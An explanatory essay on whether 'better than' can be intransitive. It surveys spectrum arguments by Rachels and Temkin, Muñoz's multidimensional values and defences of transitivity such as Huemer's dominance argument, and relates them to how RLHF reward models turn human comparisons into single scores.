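# Should an Aligned AI System's Notion of "Better" Be Allowed to Be Intransitive?

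## What does it mean for "better" to be intransitive?

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "parent of" is not. Most work in ethics, economics and decision theory assumes that "better than, all things considered" is transitive. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that it may not be. The debate now bears on AI engineering because developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and those judgements can form a cycle in which A is judged better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

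Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant whether an operation is worth the risk, and the assistant drafts three replies. Reply A is the most thorough, B the plainest and C the kindest. A doctor judges A better than B, and B better than C. If "better" is transitive, A must also be better than C, and the doctor can skip that comparison. People often take this shortcut. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014) describes a car buyer choosing among seven models, who test-drives two, drops the worse one and compares the winner with the next. This takes six comparisons, while checking every pair would take twenty-one. The method is sound only if no dropped car is better than the final winner, which transitivity guarantees.

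Now suppose the doctor does make the third comparison and finds C better than A. The three verdicts form a cycle: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Whichever reply the doctor picks, another one is better, so the ranking doesn't determine which to send.

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. The doctor might rank A above B and B above C, yet find A and C equally good. Or A and C might have no ranking, not even as equals, because thoroughness and kindness are too different to weigh against each other. Philosophers call a ranking with such gaps incomplete. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests telling a gap from a tie by making one option very slightly better or worse, for example by correcting a spelling mistake in A. If A and C were equally good, the corrected A is now better than C. If they were unranked, they may well remain so after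 such a small change. In either case no reply is better than A, so the doctor can send it. An incomplete ranking can also satisfy transitivity, as it would if no two of the three replies were ranked, because transitivity would then have nothing to apply to.

In this debate, calling "better" intransitive means that it is not always transitive. It can still be transitive in some cases. Hot coffee is better than lukewarm coffee, lukewarm coffee is better than none, and nobody doubts that hot coffee is better than none. Some authors use "intransitive" only for relations that are never transitive, so Muñoz uses "nontransitive" in *Sources of Transitivity*.

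### Where a cycle can lie

A circle of verdicts may belong to value itself, to one person's preferences or to a group's vote.

Betterness is a matter of value, not anyone's taste. On Temkin's account, saying that A is better than B, all things considered, means that an impartial judge who gave every relevant factor its due weight would have most reason to rank A higher. If betterness were cyclic, there would be most reason to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and someone who ranked the options this way would not be mistaken. Temkin and Rachels argue for this possibility with spectrum arguments, in which a series of small steps leads from one extreme to another. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the last option seems better than the first.

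A preference belongs to an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, and people's comparisons can form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste alike, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker has a sweet tooth and can easily taste the difference between one lump and three, and so prefers three to one. If the drinker did not care about having less sugar, there would be no cycle. The drinker would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would still prefer three to one, which is one of the milder violations of transitivity.

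A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. Suppose three patients, Alan, Betty and Chico, must all get the same reply. Alan ranks A over B over C, Betty ranks B over C over A, and Chico ranks C over A over B. Alan and Chico prefer A to B, Alan and Betty prefer B to C, and Betty and Chico prefer C to A, so in pairwise votes each reply loses to another by two to one, and the group has no favourite. The names come from Muñoz's version of the case, in which three people choose a snack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the French mathematician Condorcet presented this paradox in 1785. Such a cycle of majorities is now called a Condorcet cycle.

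Muñoz also attaches numbers to the three rankings. Here they can stand for how much good each reply would do each patient:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Given these numbers, the majority cycle looks like poor evidence of a cycle in value. If the best reply is the one that does the most good in total, the replies rank A, then B, then C, but the vote still cycles. A vote records which replies each patient prefers, but not by how much, so Alan's large stake in A counts for no more than Betty's small stake against it. The vote also doesn't show that any patient has circular preferences, since each patient's own ranking is transitive.

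The inference is no safer in other directions. If one voter has circular preferences and two others rank A over B over C, the majority ranking is still transitive. The coffee drinker's cycle doesn't show which cup is better, because people's preferences can rest on ignorance, confusion or, in this case, an inability to taste small differences. And if betterness did contain a cycle, someone who had compared only two of the three pairs could easily hold a transitive ranking and be wrong. Inferring one kind of cycle from another requires an extra premise, for example that whatever most people prefer is better, and the argument is then only as good as that premise.

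### Why a single score rules out a cycle

If each option has one numerical score, *u*, and one option is better than another exactly when its score is higher, then "better" must be transitive. When A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C. A cycle would require *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible because *u*(A) can't be greater than itself. For example, if A scores 7 and B scores 5, C would have to score below 5 to be worse than B and above 7 to be better than A.

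A numerical score also rules out the milder failures. A and C cannot tie, because A's score is higher, and there cannot be a gap between them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. This is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences states, a ranking has a numerical score of this kind only if it is both complete and transitive. A looser rule says that one option beats another only if its score is higher by more than some fixed margin. This rule can fit the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. If the cups score 1, 2 and 3 and the margin is 1.5, neighbouring cups count as equal, but three lumps still beat one. No margin fits the drinker who also watches sugar, because that drinker's preferences form a circle. Every move to a preferred cup would have to raise the score, so the first cup would need a higher score than itself.

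All this depends on an option's score being a single number. Muñoz lets the score be a list instead. The columns of the table give A the list (10, 0, 1), B the list (5, 2, 0) and C the list (0, 1, 2). If the better of two options is the one whose list is higher in most places, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, although no option's list ever changes. Muñoz does not recommend this rule as a theory of value, because it ignores the size of the differences. The example shows that "better" can be cyclic even when each option has a fixed value that doesn't depend on its rivals.

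Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns each outcome a single number, its utility, and ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average utility of their possible outcomes. Transitivity is one of its axioms, alongside completeness and two conditions on how preferences deal with probabilities. Much of economics and game theory relies on expected utility theory, so Temkin is right that anyone who gives up transitivity has to rebuild a great deal of theory.

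### What an AI system's "notion of better" can be

Large language models owe much of their tone and helpfulness to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers start with a model that has already learned to answer questions. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another AI system, marks the better one in each pair. They then train a reward model, usually a language model modified to give each response a single score, so that the responses marked as better tend to score higher. The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Finally, the assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm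 makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

RLHF is only one stage of training. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check whether an answer is correct, so no one has to judge which answer is better. Comparisons matter most where no such check exists, as with the three replies to the patient.

An AI system's "notion of better" can therefore be any of three things: the judgements it learned from, the reward model that developers fitted to them, or the preferences shown by its own choices. These may not agree. The judgements may well contain cycles, and Lambert lists possible intransitivity among the ways measured preferences depart from the theory. A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot contain cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise standard RLHF for this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, arguing that it imposes a strict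 order on human preferences that often have none.

Choices have to be studied separately. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, do so by describing two outcomes to a language model, for instance that it receives a pet parrot or that AIs gain the legal right to own property, and making it name the one it would prefer. They repeat each question with the options in the opposite order, to allow for effects of presentation. They also warn against confusing a reward model with the values of the system it helped to train, and there is evidence that the two links in the chain, from judgements to behaviour and from reward model to behaviour, are loose:

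- *Judgements and behaviour.* According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), most leading models of the time that had gone through preference training gave the higher probability to the preferred response in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. Coin-flipping would manage 50%.
- *Reward model and behaviour.* The experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used 13 different reward models to train the same language models. How accurately a reward model ranked pairs of responses had only a limited correlation with how much the language model improved.

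So a designer cannot assume that a cycle in the judgements will appear in the finished system, or that a reward model built to be transitive will make the system's choices transitive.

An aligned system is, roughly, one that acts on what the people it serves value, or have good reason to value. Its designers have no reason to preserve the many cycles that come from tired raters clicking the wrong box or from pooling the votes of people who disagree. The difficult case is a cycle that remains after careful reflection with full information, when A still seems better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. May an aligned AI system keep that cycle in the judgements it learns from, in its reward or in its choices, or must its designers replace it with a transitive ranking?

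## Why do some philosophers think that "better" can run in a circle?

The best-known argument for a cycle in value itself begins with a year of agony and ends with an immensely long mild pain. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, sets out 26 possible experiences of a single person, labelled A to Z:

| | How long it lasts | How much it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 100 years | slightly less than A |
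| C | 10,000 years | slightly less than B |
| D | 1 million years | slightly less than C |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 10⁴⁸ years | slightly less than X |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ years | slightly less than Y, and at each moment only slightly worse than being unconscious |

Each experience lasts a hundred times as long as the one before it. Rachels judges B worse than A because ninety-nine more years of terrible pain matter more than a slight relief. For the same reason, he judges C worse than B, D worse than C, and so on to Z. If "better" is transitive, these 25 judgments imply that A is better than Z. A is better than B and B is better than C, so A is better than C, and repeating this step eventually reaches Z. Yet Rachels strongly prefers Z, even after dwelling on its length, because its pain never gets any worse.

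A not being better than Z is enough to break transitivity. A cycle requires the stronger claim that Z is better than A. The example relies only on the weaker claim, but Rachels believes that cycles exist too.

Pummer (2018) describes Derek Parfit's 1984 work as arguably the first serious study of such spectra, though Parfit never used them to argue against transitivity. Rachels did so in a 1993 undergraduate thesis, and Temkin took up the example in a 1996 article.

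Nobody can picture 10⁵⁰ years, so Rachels also offers a series of nine headaches that each fit into a day. The first is five minutes of excruciating migraine, and the second is ten minutes of a somewhat milder one. Each headache lasts at least twice as long as the one before, until the last fills a whole day and is barely worse than unconsciousness. Rachels stipulates that whoever has a shorter headache spends the rest of the day unconscious, or no better off than that, and that dread plays no part. Most of the migraine sufferers Rachels asked preferred the mild day to the five terrible minutes. But the steps are harder to accept than those in the longer series. Only eight reductions separate the worst migraine from almost no pain, so each has to be a considerable relief, and the argument works only if doubling the duration outweighs that relief.

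### Three claims that cannot all be true

Temkin's version, which uses torture and mosquito bites, grew out of two questions he puts to lecture audiences. The first is whether it would be better, for you or someone you love, to have a certain pain for a certain time or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. The second is which of two very long lives would be better. In one, you get fifteen mosquito bites a month and also suffer two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill erases the memory and no damage remains. In the other, you get sixteen bites a month and no torture.

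At a lecture in 2012, all of the roughly forty people present chose the shorter pain, and all but one chose the extra bite. Temkin estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people asked over the years have given the same answers. These figures are a speaker's estimates from informal polls, with no record of who was asked or how many abstained. The question about the two pains also specifies no intensity, so someone can agree to it while thinking of severe pain, without considering whether a year of faint itching is better than three years of a slightly fainter itch. Rachels admits that the steps near the mild end are the most tempting to deny, but thinks that even there a 99% cut in duration is worth a slight increase in intensity. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"* suggests that people give these answers because they rely on a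 mental shortcut about similarity. So the polls are decent evidence that both judgements come naturally to people, but much weaker evidence that both are true.

Temkin joins the two answers with a series of lives. All of them include fifteen bites a month. The first adds the two years of torture, and each later life adds a slightly milder pain that lasts a few times longer, until the last one adds a pain no worse than one more bite a month. The series brings three claims into conflict:

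- *Transitivity.* "Better than" is transitive.
- *The First Standard View.* In general, a more intense pain for a shorter time is better than a less intense pain for a longer time, if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough.
- *The Second Standard View.* In general, an intense pain of significant duration is worse than a much milder pain of virtually any duration, if the intense pain would do serious harm to a life and the mild one would do little.

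The First Standard View ranks every life above its successor. The Second Standard View ranks the last life above the first, which transitivity forbids.

The contradiction follows only if the series reaches mild pain in a finite number of steps, which it might not do if the reductions in pain had to keep shrinking. Suppose agony scores 100 and mild pain scores 1. If each step covers half the remaining distance, the series never reaches 1. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raised this objection, comparing the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, repairs the argument by assuming that a longer duration can outweigh some fixed reduction in pain, whatever the starting level. If that reduction is 3 points, 33 steps lead from 100 to 1. Carlson finds this stronger claim just as plausible as the weaker one, and adds that people can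 probably distinguish only a finite number of pain levels anyway.

The Second Standard View would be false if the badness of a pain were its intensity multiplied by its duration, because the mild pain would then be worse than torture if it lasted long enough. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of well-being, accept this, so they can keep transitivity. Temkin thinks few people will follow them, and points to other cases where adding seems wrong. Adding implies that a vast enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent ones, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. It also implies that an oyster's existence, if it goes on long enough, is better for the one who lives it than a million years of flourishing human life, and that enough people each getting one lick of a lollipop could make up for an innocent person's years of agony and lonely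 death. Most people reject all three claims, but they rely on the same kind of intuition as the verdict about torture, so a utilitarian who distrusts that verdict will distrust these rejections too.

For many years Temkin argued that "better" is not transitive. Temkin now considers that claim too strong and describes the arguments as impossibility arguments, which show that at least one of their premises must be false but not which one. Temkin compares the problem to that of a juggler with too many fragile balls in the air, who decides to let one drop, cannot bear to lose it, and snatches it back but loses another. Temkin expects no agreement for years to come about which premise to reject.

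Rachels concludes that transitivity is false. On his account, the principle is appealing largely because we picture value as a line, with better things further to the right. People once pictured time as a single line too, with every event at some point on it, until Einstein showed that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. The analogy shows that a natural picture can be wrong, but whether the picture of value is wrong still depends on the examples.

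### Does a thing's value depend on what you compare it with?

Temkin traces the conflict to two ways of thinking about value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, so you can evaluate A and B separately and then compare the results. If each result is a number, "better" has to be transitive, for the reason given in the previous section. It also follows that whether A is better than B cannot depend on whether C is available, and that if A and B are equally good, they must compare in the same way with everything else.

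On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can change with the comparison. When two neighbouring lives in the mosquito series are compared, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration. When the first life is compared with the last, the relevant difference seems to be that torture wrecks part of a life and an extra bite does not. So each life can be better than the next by the standard that suits that pair, while the last is better than the first by the standard that suits those two. On this view, all of these verdicts are correct, and together they form a circle.

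This does not let A be better than B while B is also better than A, because A and B make up one pair with one set of relevant factors. Temkin agrees in *Reply to Horta* that two outcomes can never each be better than the other on either view. The Essentially Comparative View also does not guarantee a cycle. It removes a reason to expect transitivity, but whether a cycle appears depends on how the standards change from one pair to the next.

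Many familiar principles apply to some comparisons but not others, so the standard for "better" can change from one comparison to the next. The Pareto principle, for example, favours an outcome that benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off, and people usually apply it only when both outcomes contain the same people. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, argues that a principle is essentially comparative if it applies when one outcome is compared with a second but not with a third.

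### A circle made by who exists

Principles about future people give the clearest example. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Temkin develops this into the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, we should want people who will exist regardless of our choice to be as well off as possible. Our only concern for people whose existence depends on our choice should be to avoid harming them. An outcome harms such a person only if they would also exist, and be better off, in another available outcome.

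Muñoz gives a case in which a principle of this kind produces a full cycle. Each of three possible worlds contains two people, and the numbers show how well their lives go:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both A and B, and he is better off in A. Betty would have a very good life in B, but leaving her out harms nobody, because she doesn't exist in A. So A is better than B. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she has 20 in B and 5 in C, so B is better than C. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he has 20 in C and 5 in A, so C is better than A, which completes the circle. Ranking the outcomes by total well-being would give no circle, since the totals are 15 for A and 25 each for B and C.

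If all three worlds are available at once, only the part of the view about harm applies, because nobody exists in all three. Temkin measures a person's harm against the best available outcome for that person. Chico's harm in World A is 15, because he could have had 20. Alan's harm in World B is 5, and Betty's in World C is 15. If these harms add up, B involves the least harm, although A was better than B when they were the only two options. Adding C has changed how A and B compare, which cannot happen on the Internal Aspects View.

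Temkin's own example breaks transitivity without a cycle. Ten billion people now live at level 1,000. In outcome IV, they rise to 1,100 and another ten billion people come to exist at 800. In outcome V, they fall to 800 and the same newcomers live at 1,100. The Narrow Person-Affecting View ranks IV above the present state, and the present state above V. But when IV and V are the only options, the same people exist in both and the two groups only swap levels, so the view ranks the outcomes as equally good. Transitivity would require IV to be better than V.

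An example from Temkin gives a reason to take such a view seriously. He imagines a world in which each person spends one day in hell and then eternity in heaven. Each day after the first, twice as many people arrive as have arrived before, so hell holds twice as many people as heaven. In a second world, people arrive at the same rate, but each spends one day in heaven and then eternity in hell. The second world looks better if we compare the two day by day. Yet everyone who ever lives would be better off in the first, and Temkin has no doubt that it is the better world. The example supports attention to how particular people fare over their whole lives, but it falls well short of supporting the neutrality about new people that produced the circle.

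Temkin also admits that the Narrow Person-Affecting View is implausible in many cases, such as Parfit's non-identity problem, in which our choice determines who will be born. One can also take a cycle as a reason to drop the principle that produces it. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) does this with a related rule, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Where some lives are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as others, the paper rejects this reasoning, "though intuitive", because it would lead to cycles of betterness.

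### Can fixed values form a circle?

Changing standards explain the circle of worlds well, because each comparison involves a different person, but they explain the pain series less well. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, observes that the same two factors, intensity and duration, matter throughout the pain series, and that both are internal features of the experiences. Persson accepts Temkin's explanation for some cases about who exists, but suspects that Temkin merely assumes a change of factors in the pain series because transitivity seems to fail there.

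Persson's alternative relies on people's inability to feel small differences between stimuli. Suppose three painful stimuli, X, Y and Z, have strengths of one, two and three units, and a person feels a difference only when the strengths differ by at least two. Then X and Y hurt equally, and so do Y and Z, but Z hurts more than X. Persson takes these to be facts about the pains themselves, because a pain can't be worse in a way the person doesn't feel. Now let X last 60 seconds, Y 59 and Z 58. Y is better than X because it hurts the same and ends sooner, and Z is better than Y for the same reason. But Z hurts noticeably more than X, and if that outweighs its being two seconds shorter, X is better than Z.

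Temkin replies that if Y's value depends only on Y's own features, then Y has one value. X and Z have different values, so Y can match one of them but not both. If Y seems to match both, either this is an illusion or Y's value changes with the comparison, which is the Essentially Comparative View. Temkin also points out that people can notice the steps in a spectrum argument, whereas Persson's example depends on differences too small to feel. This second reply is a serious objection, because Persson's mechanism suits a coffee drinker who cannot taste one lump of sugar, but Rachels's argument requires every reduction in pain to make a difference. Temkin also complained that nobody had offered even a broad sketch of an Internal Aspects View that doesn't represent values as numbers on a line.

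Muñoz later separated three assumptions that together guarantee transitivity. The first is that the better option is the one with the higher value. The second is that an option's value stays the same whatever it is compared with. The third is that values can be ranked like numbers on a line. Temkin gets cycles by rejecting the second assumption. Muñoz keeps it and rejects the third, using the lists described in the previous section, which have one entry for each way of being good.

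The entries need not stand for people. Suppose the doctor's three replies have these merits, on a scale of ten:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Plainness | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Kindness | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the better reply is the one that wins on most dimensions, then A beats B on thoroughness and kindness, B beats C on thoroughness and plainness, and C beats A on plainness and kindness. This is the same circle as in the doctor's verdicts. Adding the scores instead would give A 16, B 18 and C 17, a transitive ranking with B at the top.

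Muñoz also tries a less crude rule than majority vote, on a spectrum of populations:

| | Number of people | Quality of each life |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10¹¹ | 100 |
| P2 | 10¹² | 99 |
| … | … | … |
| P50 | 10⁶⁰ | 51 |
| … | … | … |
| P100 | 10¹¹⁰ | 1 |

Each population has two fixed scores, its average quality of life and its total well-being. If the averages of two populations differ by less than 99 points, the one with the higher total is better. If they differ by 99 or more, the one with the higher average is better. Under this rule, every population is better than the one before it, but P1 is better than P100. The small steps are unnecessary, since P100 is better than P50, P50 is better than P1, and P1 is better than P100. Muñoz calls the rule simplistic, and it has an odd result. P100 is better than P2, even though P2's members live almost as well as P1's. A lower threshold would move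 this sudden jump elsewhere in the series without removing it.

A rule can produce a circle without a sharp threshold if large differences count for disproportionately more than small ones. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives an example about preferences rather than betterness. Fred can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or veal for $6. Each step up in price adds 0.3 in taste and subtracts only 0.001 for the extra $2, which Fred hardly notices. Switching from veal back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste but saves $4, which Fred does notice and values at 0.799. Each switch is a net gain, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, veal to spaghetti, and pizza to veal. Baumann thinks Fred is rational, but holds that preferences must be transitive when only one criterion matters.

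The same arithmetic fits Rachels's series. Suppose that a difference of *n* steps in intensity counts for *n*² and one of *n* steps in duration counts for 20*n*. Between neighbours, the drop in intensity counts for 1 and the extra time for 20, so the longer pain is worse. Between A and Z, which are 25 steps apart, the drop in intensity counts for 625 and the extra time for 500, so Z is better. These weights are invented, but the pattern matches Rachels's explanation that differences in intensity always matter, and matter dramatically more once they are large enough. In the journal version of the argument, Rachels (1998) says that pains enormously different in intensity differ in kind.

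Temkin claims to have encountered such a circle when considering a fireplace for his home. An $800 fireplace seemed better than none, and a double-sided one for $1,100 seemed worth the extra $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for something the household would rarely use. Muñoz treats cost and comfort as two fixed dimensions, where a large difference in cost is decisive but a small one is not. Richard Kraut, reviewing Temkin's book, suspects a simpler cause, which is that Temkin did not know how much use or pleasure the fireplaces would bring. Kraut's explanation seems likelier, and it is a reason to look for missing information before concluding that value itself is circular.

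Muñoz can also reproduce the circle of worlds with fixed values. World A becomes the list (10, –, 5), B becomes (5, 20, –) and C becomes (–, 5, 20), and a comparison skips any person who is missing from either list. Each pair is ranked as before. Muñoz still thinks this account differs from Temkin's, because World B is good for Betty whatever the alternative, and a value that excludes Betty whenever the alternative is World A leaves this out. But some philosophers hold that a theory of value consists only of its verdicts about which things are at least as good as which. If they are right, two theories that agree on every pair are the same theory written in two ways. Muñoz suspects that they are wrong but doesn't claim to have settled the question. The accounts do differ when a third option is available. On Muñoz's lists, A is better than B whether or not C is available, while on Temkin's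 measure of harm, B is better than A once C is available.

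## What are the best reasons to hold that "better" is transitive?

Almost every philosopher who discusses the transitivity of "better" accepts it, according to Muñoz. In *The Costs of Transitivity*, Kagan (2015) grants Temkin that transitivity conflicts with other value judgements that many people hold deeply, but he mostly keeps it. He finds only one of Temkin's examples, which involves infinity, particularly troubling. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of offers that gets someone with circular preferences to pay for nothing. Some other defences try to derive a contradiction from circular rankings, and others try to explain why such rankings look convincing even though "better" is transitive.

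### Does "better" mean "has more goodness"?

"Heavier" is transitive because if one stone has more weight than a second, and the second has more than a third, then the first has more than the third. John Broome holds that all comparatives work this way, and that the transitivity of "better" is therefore a truth of logic. *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity* (Bosco, 2020) gives the natural reading of "better", on which A is better than B if A's goodness exceeds B's.

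Michael Huemer's version of the argument has two premises. The first is that "A is better than B" means that A has a higher degree of goodness than B, and the second is that a thing's degree of goodness belongs to that thing alone. If both are true, ranking three things means ranking three fixed degrees, and "higher" is transitive for degrees. Temkin denies the second premise. He concludes that transitivity is not true by definition, because he can state the Essentially Comparative View without contradiction. Muñoz's lists suggest that the argument also assumes that degrees of goodness are ordered like numbers.

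An invented comparative shows what is at stake. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, calls one object "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller. If their heights differ by less than two inches, the heavier one is more ertnog. Take three objects:

| | Height (inches) | Weight (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 |

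A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because both times the heights are close and the first object is heavier. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A. A defender of Broome can reply that "more ertnog" only looks like a comparative, since there is no quantity of ertnogness that C has more of. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether "better" is like "heavier" or like "more ertnog". That depends on whether goodness is a single quantity, which the two sides dispute.

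Temkin can also reply that, even if the English word "better" is transitive by definition, a different relation could be the one that matters for choice: the relation that holds when an impartial judge has most reason to prefer one outcome to another. The grammar of "better" can't show that this relation is transitive. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, expects little from pursuing the argument from meaning any further. This seems right, since the argument shows at most that Temkin needs a new word for the relation he has in mind.

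### Adding up the pains in two ways

Huemer's dominance argument tries to get a contradiction out of the circle itself. Suppose four pains form a circle: P1 is better than P2, P2 than P3, P3 than P4, and P4 than P1. Put P1 and P3 into an odd bundle, and P2 and P4 into an even bundle. There are two ways to match the bundles pain by pain:

| | Odd bundle | Even bundle | Better pain |
|---|---|---|---|
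| First matching | P1 | P2 | P1 (odd) |
| | P3 | P4 | P3 (odd) |
| Second matching | P3 | P2 | P2 (even) |
| | P1 | P4 | P4 (even) |

Under the first matching, the odd bundle seems better because every pain in it is better than its partner. Under the second, the even bundle seems better for the same reason. But the bundles haven't changed, and two things can't each be better than the other.

Huemer's own series has a hundred pains, from a year of horrific torture to 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort. He rejects the judgement that the torture is worse than the discomfort. Without that judgement, the even bundle is no longer better in every pair of the second matching, and the contradiction disappears.

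The argument needs a dominance principle: if every part of one whole is better than the matching part of another, the first whole is better. This principle has to be plausible in its own right, because swapping the pains one at a time can't prove it to someone who rejects transitivity. Each swap makes things worse, but inferring that all fifty swaps together make things worse requires transitivity.

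It is plausible, but a believer in the Essentially Comparative View has an answer. The mildness of the last pain matters a lot when the only alternative is torture. But in the even bundle, that pain comes with two years of torture only slightly less intense than the worst. So nobody who gets that bundle escapes torture, and the odd bundle looks better when one compares the two as wholes. *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than* (2016) calls Huemer's objection powerful but likewise concludes that opponents of transitivity have a plausible response.

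A later version of the argument blocks this answer by giving each pain to a different person. Take Rachels's 26 pains, A to Z, and 26 people who are exactly alike in their capacity for pain and everything else that affects well-being. Each person gets one pain. Two principles then apply:

- *Permutation.* Every way of assigning the 26 pains to the 26 people is equally good as far as general well-being is concerned.
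- *Dominance.* If everyone is better off in one assignment than in another, it is better as far as general well-being is concerned.

Now suppose everyone moves up one letter, so that the person with B gets A, the person with C gets B, and so on, while the person with A gets Z. If the pains form a circle, all 26 people are better off, so by Dominance the new assignment is better. But the same 26 pains have gone to people who are exactly alike, so by Permutation the new assignment is only as good as the old one. After 26 such moves, everyone would have their original pain again, even though each move would have made them better off.

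Temkin describes a case that seems to count against Permutation. In the first outcome, a hundred patients suffer from a disease, the first patient by 1 unit, the second by 2, and so on up to 100. In the second outcome, the first patient suffers 100 units and everyone else suffers one unit less than before. The total suffering is the same, but Temkin sees some reason to prefer the first outcome, because one patient has a strong complaint against the second outcome and nobody has more than a slight complaint against the first. But Permutation is only about general well-being, not individual complaints, and Temkin accepts that the outcomes are equally good from an impersonal point of view.

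The remaining option for an opponent of transitivity is to reject Dominance and compare the assignments as wholes rather than person by person. But then the fact that everyone is better off would no longer be enough to show that well-being has improved. This is much harder to accept than what rejecting Dominance implies for Huemer's bundles, because here there is no torture elsewhere in a person's bundle to explain why a gain doesn't count.

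### Can something good be worse than something bad?

Each of the series that Rachels and Temkin use contains only good things or only bad things. Someone who gave up transitivity could therefore still hope for some guidance: at least choose something good over something bad. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, puts this hope in doubt with lives that mix pleasure and pain and are otherwise neutral:

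| | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 100 million years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | about 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, nearly ecstasy | about 17 million years, mild |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | about 34 million years, milder still |

Each life has half as much time in pleasure as the one before and twice as much in pain, while the intensities change only slightly. Each life is worse than its predecessor if duration outweighs slight differences in intensity, but Z is better than A if ecstasy and agony outweigh any amount of mild feeling. This is the familiar cycle, except that now A seems bad and Z seems good.

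Nebel adds the badness principle, that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too, and 23 more such steps lead to the conclusion that Z is bad. The argument doesn't assume transitivity. Someone who accepts the circle must either reject the principle, and accept that a life can be worse than a bad life without being bad, or deny that any of these lives is good or bad. Nebel finds both options absurd.

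The principle fits the way adjectives usually work. If Sally is tall for her kindergarten class and a classmate is taller, the classmate is tall for the class too. Temkin has offered "hairy" as an exception. If we start with an evenly covered head and repeatedly add many hairs while making the covering slightly less even, each head seems hairier than the last, yet the final head has a bald spot six inches across. Nebel replies that if extra hair makes a head hairier, it should also count towards whether the head is hairy. Desire also supports the principle, since it is hard to imagine someone who wants one outcome and prefers a second to it but doesn't want the second.

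An opponent could say that good and bad depend on a point of reference. Before Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing, it made sense to hope that she would keep them. Given the life she actually led, with its particular joys and trials, it is reasonable not to wish that she had. The point of reference might also shift along the series. Nebel answers by fixing it at the choice of whether to bring someone into existence with one of these lives. From that neutral position, each step still seems to make the life worse, yet Z still seems better than A.

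The badness principle may be closer to transitivity than it appears, though. If a bad life is one that is worse than some neutral life, the principle means that anything worse than a life that is worse than neutral is also worse than neutral. This is transitivity with the neutral life as one of its three terms. A committed opponent of transitivity will reject the principle for the same reasons they reject the general rule. Nebel's argument is strongest against people who think, as most do, that a year of agony is bad regardless of what it is compared with.

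### Are the intuitions reliable?

Another way to defend transitivity is to explain why people would see a circle even if there were none. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, suggests that when two options are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people tend to go by the clear difference. Neighbouring pains in Rachels's series are nearly alike in intensity, so people go by duration and choose the shorter one. Agony and very mild pain differ clearly in intensity, so intensity matters again. Ignoring one slight reduction in intensity does little harm, but over 25 steps the ignored reductions add up to the whole difference between agony and near-unconsciousness.

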